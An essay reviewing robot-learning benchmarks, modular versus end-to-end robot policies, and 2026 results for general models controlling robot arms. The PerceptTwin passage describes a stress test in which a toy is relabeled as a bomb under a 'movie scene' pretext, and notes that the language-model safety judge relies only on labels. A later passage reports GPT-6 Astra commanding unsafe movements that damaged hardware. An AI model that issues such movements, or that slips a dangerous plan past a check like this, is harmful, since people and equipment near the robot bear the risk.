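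Deng and colleagues chose the version of GenPA they reported from ten saved during training, using the same LIBERO trials that produced its score. Picking the best version, a possible form of overfitting, raised the average over three training runs only from 98.53% to 98.87%, far too little to explain a 15-point fall on LIBERO-Plus. Other groups found similar falls. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0% on LIBERO and 82.5% on LIBERO-Plus for its model, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% and 80.03% for another.

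### Harder tests, and how long they last

The best reply to Paull's worry is that when a test becomes too easy, researchers build a harder one, and robots then start to pass it. In 2025 the best model that Fei and colleagues tested without extra training scored 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus. About a year later, π0.5 reached 85.9%, although perhaps two points of the difference come from cleaner instructions. Progress on another variant was faster. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that models scoring over 90% on LIBERO nearly collapsed when objects moved or tasks changed slightly. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) lists 82.4% on the same test for a system in which Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, directs a learned robot policy.

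That system partly returns to modular design, with separate parts for planning and movement. *AgenticRoboRL* also trained its own planner while leaving the underlying robot policy unchanged. Success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 19.2% to 72.2% without any training on the altered tasks. With a better planner, a robot can evidently succeed much more often using the same movement skills, though several of the single policies in the table above still score higher.

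Such progress is real, but developers can also train for a harder test. *MemoryVLA++* (2026) reports 73.1% on LIBERO-Plus without training on the benchmark's data and 82.7% with it. When Fei and colleagues trained a model on more than 20,000 examples with similar alterations, success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from a new starting position rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. An overall score can hide such differences. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall for a model that scored 96.2% from new starting positions but only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout.

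Paull's 2022 plan was based on graded difficulty, which makes an overall score more informative. LIBERO-Plus has five levels, and the model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) scored 80.4% on the easiest and 53.3% on the hardest. But the levels are based on how four existing models performed, so they will become less useful as models improve. *VABAR* (2026), a proposal for a new robot benchmark, requires that organizers be able to widen the range of variations and add more complex tasks as robots improve, so that the benchmark lasts.

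These tests are all simulations, but Deng and colleagues also ran a physical test in which a robot arm had to unplug a USB connector and insert it into another port. GenPA succeeded in 92% of 50 trials under normal room lighting and in 52% when the only light came from a phone's LED. π0.5 succeeded in 74% and 24%, respectively. Both models had scored above 96% under the simulated lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus. Inserting a plug demands more precision than most LIBERO tasks, so the comparison is not exact, but a developer who had relied on the simulated scores would have thought the lighting problem was solved.

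## Robots built on foundation models, 2023 to 2026

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from co-authored papers, so the claims below are those of Paull's group. *Agentic Scene Policies* (Morin, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) does specify his role, listing him as the lead advisor, whose feedback shaped the experiments and who wrote and proofread parts of the text.

The abstract of *Object-Centric Agentic Robot Policies*, which Mila lists among Paull's publications, describes end-to-end policies as promising but says they struggle with complex instructions and new scenes. They also take in only a short stretch of input at a time, which limits the tasks they can do over larger spaces. For example, by the time a robot reaches the hallway, its input may no longer include a mug it passed in the kitchen two minutes earlier.

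These end-to-end policies are mainly vision-language-action models. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it to copy recorded robot movements. They hope its general knowledge will carry over to objects and requests that aren't in the recordings. Morin and colleagues argued that such models still need extra training on a specific task to do it very well.

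### A map, an inventory and a set of tools

*Agentic Scene Policies* has nearly the same abstract and design as the system Mila lists, so the two are probably the same system or successive versions of it. The system is modular, and several of its parts contain foundation models. A person might ask the robot, for example, to put the egg that is near the tomato in the pan.

1. The robot photographs the scene with a camera that also measures distance. One model outlines each object, and the program stores the object's 3D shape, its pictures and a numerical description from CLIP that can be compared with text. Together these form the object map.
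2. A language model, called the agent, asks a search tool for "egg". The tool finds the three closest matches in the map, and a second model checks each picture. Real matches enter an inventory under names such as egg_0 and egg_1.
3. The agent asks other tools for the distance from each egg to the tomato and picks the nearer egg.
4. It asks an interaction tool to grab that egg. This tool chooses one of seven hand-written skills, finds the part of the object to touch if that matters, and passes the target to a conventional motion planner.

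The agent receives only the inventory and the name of whatever the robot is holding, not the images or the map. Each tool reports whether it worked and, if not, why, so the agent can try again. In the version for whole rooms, a person first drives the robot around to collect one to five views, and a navigation tool then takes the robot to the right object.

Morin and colleagues compared their modular system with two vision-language-action models, π0-FAST and π0.5, on 15 tabletop tasks such as ringing a bell or pulling out a thumbtack. They also tested a stripped-down version of their system, and ran 540 trials in total on real robot arms, with ten attempts per task. The modular system did better than both models on 13 of the 15 tasks. The two models were good at opening drawers but succeeded in only about 20% of attempts overall.

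The trials support only part of the diagnosis. The models confused left with right and near with far, but gripper failures, such as hovering over the correct object without grasping it, were by far the most common. π0.5 made some progress in 75% of its trials, so it often seems to have understood the request and failed at the movement. The comparison also wasn't quite even. The group ran the models on a different arm that matched the models' training data, and the group's own system had skills that suited the chosen tasks.

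The modular system's failures were easier to trace. Morin and colleagues attributed 31 of them to perception. When a keyboard was upside down, for example, the model that finds object parts tended to look for the space bar in its usual place. More fundamentally, the group acknowledged that hand-written skills offer no clear way to fold a shirt or make a bed. Learned skills might handle such tasks, but the group expected them to work on fewer kinds of object.

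### Testing a plan before the robot moves

*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) turns a robot's object map into a simulated copy of the room, runs a plan there, and uses a language model to revise the plan before the robot carries it out. The paper opens with the saying that simulations are "doomed to succeed", which Paull had discussed with Courchesne years earlier.

The program finds a matching 3D model for each object in a database, or generates one from the robot's pictures, and places it where the robot saw the object. A language model then decides what the robot can do with each object, such as open it, slice it or pick it up. Every action has conditions. To open something, for instance, the robot must be near it and have a free hand. In one of the group's test scenes, a one-armed robot in a kitchen had to put a mug in the fridge.

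| Step | A natural first plan | A plan that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the mug | Go to the fridge |
| 2 | Pick up the mug | Open the fridge |
| 3 | Go to the fridge | Go to the mug |
| 4 | Open the fridge (fails: hand not free) | Pick up the mug |
| 5 | – | Go to the fridge |
| 6 | – | Put the mug in the fridge |

The simulation stops the first plan at step 4 and returns an error message. Some bad plans still run to the end, so a second language model, the judge, compares the room before and after. When one planner had to put a bell pepper in a cooler, the judge flagged that the pepper was on top of the cooler instead of inside it. The judge also checks for danger, and it flagged a knife left within about 0.75 meters of a person.

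Gauthier and colleagues tested three planners on five tasks, with five runs of each and up to five rounds of feedback.

| Planner | Success before feedback | Success after feedback | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 88% | 64 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8% | 48% | 40 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0% | 12% | 12 |

The average gain of about 39% in the abstract is therefore 39 percentage points. Each success rate comes from only 25 runs, so GPT-5 went from 6 successes to 22. Success was measured in the same simulation that supplied the feedback, and the paper reports no runs on a physical robot. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the feedback and how much from trying again.

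In a separate study, 93 people predicted whether plans would succeed from a video of either the robot's map or the simulated plan. For plans that broke an action's conditions, the simulation improved their accuracy by up to 18% on average, though the paper doesn't specify whether this means percentage points. Some improvement was to be expected, because the simulated video could show the error message. For plans in which every step ran but the result might be wrong, the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

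The check depends on the map being right. In one test, Gauthier and colleagues relabeled a plastic toy as a bomb and asked the planner to carry it to a laptop next to a person and set it off, supposedly for a movie scene. The judge flagged the dangerous plans because of the label, so it would presumably have let a real bomb through if the map had labeled it a toy. The check also handles physics poorly. Slicing an onion changes only a text record, so the check can't account for the knife slipping, and the conditions for picking up a mug don't include whether the gripper can hold it.

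The map can also go out of date, because someone may move an object before the simulation is ready. Building a simulation of about 30 objects took around five minutes with database models and an hour with generated ones. Paull's group has worked on this problem separately, with a method called FlowMaps. According to an abstract on Mila's page, FlowMaps learns household routines to predict where objects have gone, and it outperformed earlier methods in over 600 simulated and real searches.

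### Unfamiliar inputs and unsafe learning

A robot in daily use also needs to detect unfamiliar inputs, but a network gets worse at this as it learns more tasks. *TOOD* (ElAraby, Nashed and Paull, 2026) measures this ability as the chance that a familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than an unfamiliar one, where 50% is no better than guessing. In one run, the measure fell by 35 percentage points for the first task's images, although the network still classified them well. Their familiarity scores had dropped from about 18 to 6, into the range of scores for unfamiliar images.

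The group's remedy calculates a separate score for each task, uses a few stored examples to put the scores back on a common scale, and takes the highest. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one version raised the measure by 0.2 to 8.1 points, depending on how the network was trained. The remedy needs no retraining, but with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it still accepted between 59% and 75% of the unfamiliar ones.

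*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026, with Paull as last author) addresses harm during learning. Before each update, the method finds a small change to the policy that would make it perform worse. It then calculates the update from that worse policy and applies it to the original one. In the paper's simplified mathematical example, for a rare action three standard deviations from what the policy normally does, the formula gives an update about 30% larger than usual if the action is unsafe and 24% smaller if it is safe.

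Mani and colleagues added the method to several existing algorithms and tested them on four simulated tasks, two that required avoiding hazards and two that required running without falling. The method improved safety, performance or both on every task and made episodes with very high costs less common. The agents still had accidents while learning. Neither paper tested a deployed robot.

### The case for larger end-to-end models

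The opposing view is that larger models trained on more varied data will generalize without anyone building a map for them. A map records only the properties its designers thought of, such as shape, position and name, and omits others, such as softness and weight. A mistake in outlining an object also carries into every later step, as the 31 perception failures illustrate. A single learned policy has no such fixed boundaries, and people can improve it by adding data instead of writing another skill.

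In March 2025, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, which adapts its general-purpose Gemini model to control robots. A month later, the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, which it said could generalize to the open world and clean up with a mobile robot. In November 2025 it followed with π\*0.6, which also learns from its own experience to improve its success rate and speed on real tasks. The group's comparison with π0.5 is therefore weak evidence about later models.

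The most striking evidence for scale came in September 2026 from a model that nobody had fine-tuned for the test. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose the target positions of two simulated arms from camera images and readings of the arms' positions, with no object map and no learned robot policy beneath it. On RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks, Astra had a higher average success rate than all 40 public robot policies. The table gives success rates in percent for Astra, two of the strongest public policies, π0.5 and an older OpenAI model.

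| Model | Average | Generalization | Precision | Long tasks | Memory | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 38.7 | 31.0 |
| DM0.5 | 19.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 19.5 | 47.4 | 2.1 |
| GalaxeaVLA (G0.5) | 14.9 | 12.8 | 20.4 | 32.3 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| π0.5 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The last column fits the diagnosis from Paull's group quite well, because the specialized policies almost always failed at open-ended tasks. When told to stack blocks in a described order, for example, Astra succeeded in 40% of trials and the best public policy in 2.7%. But Astra did this without the group's remedy. It was much worse at careful movement, with 2% at building a tower against 78.7% for the best policy. Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the other policies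 did not, so its average lead of three points is less secure than the pattern across columns.

Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, then tested nine general-purpose models on a real two-armed robot. The title refers to Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Between July and October 2026, the best score doubled about every 54 days. The best models scored 45% to 48%, so the score can't keep doubling for long, since one more doubling would nearly reach the maximum. Progress was still very fast for models that were not designed mainly to move robots.

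### Failures on physical robots in 2026

Those scores give credit for partial progress. Leet and colleagues found that finishing a whole task within the 40-action limit was fairly rare, though the five stronger models stacked bowls successfully in at least 70% of trials. More actions would help, but a trial already took several minutes. Models also made errors they could not undo, such as knocking objects off the table, bumping a safe shut before filling it, and squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. In 180 attempts at standing up two bottles, they got one bottle upright six times and never both. GPT-6 Astra graded the trials from video, including its own, so small differences call for some caution.

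Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real arms but, according to Leet and colleagues, stopped after 33 recorded trials because the model repeatedly commanded unsafe movements that damaged the hardware. In their own tests, Leet and colleagues put ordinary software between the model and the arms to limit how far each arm could move at once, so even a policy without a map had a hand-written safety check.

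Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), is mainly about checking learned policies during deployment. One proposed monitor checks for movements that are inconsistent from one moment to the next, and another checks for a lack of progress. Neither requires recordings of past failures. This approach could make an end-to-end policy more reliable without replacing it.

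Robots can also be improved in ways other than adding data. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (Cui, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy trained on 23 hours of demonstrations outperformed large vision-language-action models by 56% in tests without further training. All of this evidence comes from tests that researchers set up, so it helps show how robots fail, but not how often a robot would fail over months in a home or factory.

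### Where the two views predict different results

In the clearest test, researchers would give both kinds of system the same arm and instructions, and spread the objects across one table, then one room, then several rooms. If the diagnosis from Paull's group is right, the end-to-end policy's success rate should fall much faster than the other system's as more objects leave its view, even when the policy is large. Advocates of scale should expect that difference to shrink with each generation of models and eventually disappear.

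They should also expect outside checks to matter less as models improve. So far, *PerceptTwin* suggests the opposite, since GPT-5, the strongest of its three planners, gained the most from feedback. But GPT-5 started at 24%, which left plenty of room for improvement. A planner that started at 95% could gain at most five points, so repeating the experiment with a much stronger model would be more informative.

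Combining the approaches doesn't guarantee an advantage. On NVIDIA's leaderboard for RoboLab, a simulated benchmark, VoLo, which adds an agent to a vision-language-action model, succeeded in 339 of 1,200 trials, compared with 336 for π0.5 alone. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) studies a closer combination, in which a general model writes the robot's program and can call a vision-language-action model for short movements such as grasping a cube. If general models become precise enough to make those movements themselves, this system should lose its advantage over the general model alone. Otherwise, it should keep that advantage on tasks like building a tower, where understanding the instruction was never the main difficulty.
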